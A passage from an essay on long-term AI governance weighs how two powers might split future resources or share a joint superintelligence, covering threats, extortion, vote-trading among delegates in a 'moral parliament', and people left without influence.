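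Moving the threats to an early negotiation still reduces the direct harm they can do. In Moorhouse's example, the two powers now hold a total of 20 units, or 0.2 per cent of the 10,000 they could eventually control. Even if they spent all 20 on carrying out threats, at a harm ratio of 100, the direct harm would subtract only 0.2 on the scale where the whole future is worth 1. After a division, the powers could spend all 10,000 units on carrying out threats, and could keep making new ones as long as both survived. But a threat carried out today might start a war that destroyed the future, so the total loss could be much greater than 0.2.

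Extortion would have longer-lasting effects under a permanent joint superintelligence than under a division of the stars. A power that divides the stars and later gives in to a demand may still recover, resist the next demand or find an ally. But a power that accepts a quarter of the influence over the joint superintelligence may never get another chance to negotiate. It would therefore have a strong reason to resist during the talks, and its rival would have an equally strong reason to press its demands.

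Threats could also return inside the joint system. If delegates in the moral parliament could trade votes, one that cared nothing for animals could threaten to vote for their mistreatment unless another delegate made concessions. The designers might prevent this more easily than a court could prevent threats between independent powers, because a single system could examine its own delegates' reasons. They could require each delegate to vote as it would if no other delegate could reward it for changing its vote. Both countries would have to agree on that rule before the system existed, and the country better placed to make threats would have less reason to accept it.

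People outside the two governments might have no influence. People in other countries, and Americans and Chinese who disagreed with their leaders, would face a singleton whose values others had negotiated. In a divided future, they might at least be able to move from one camp to the other.
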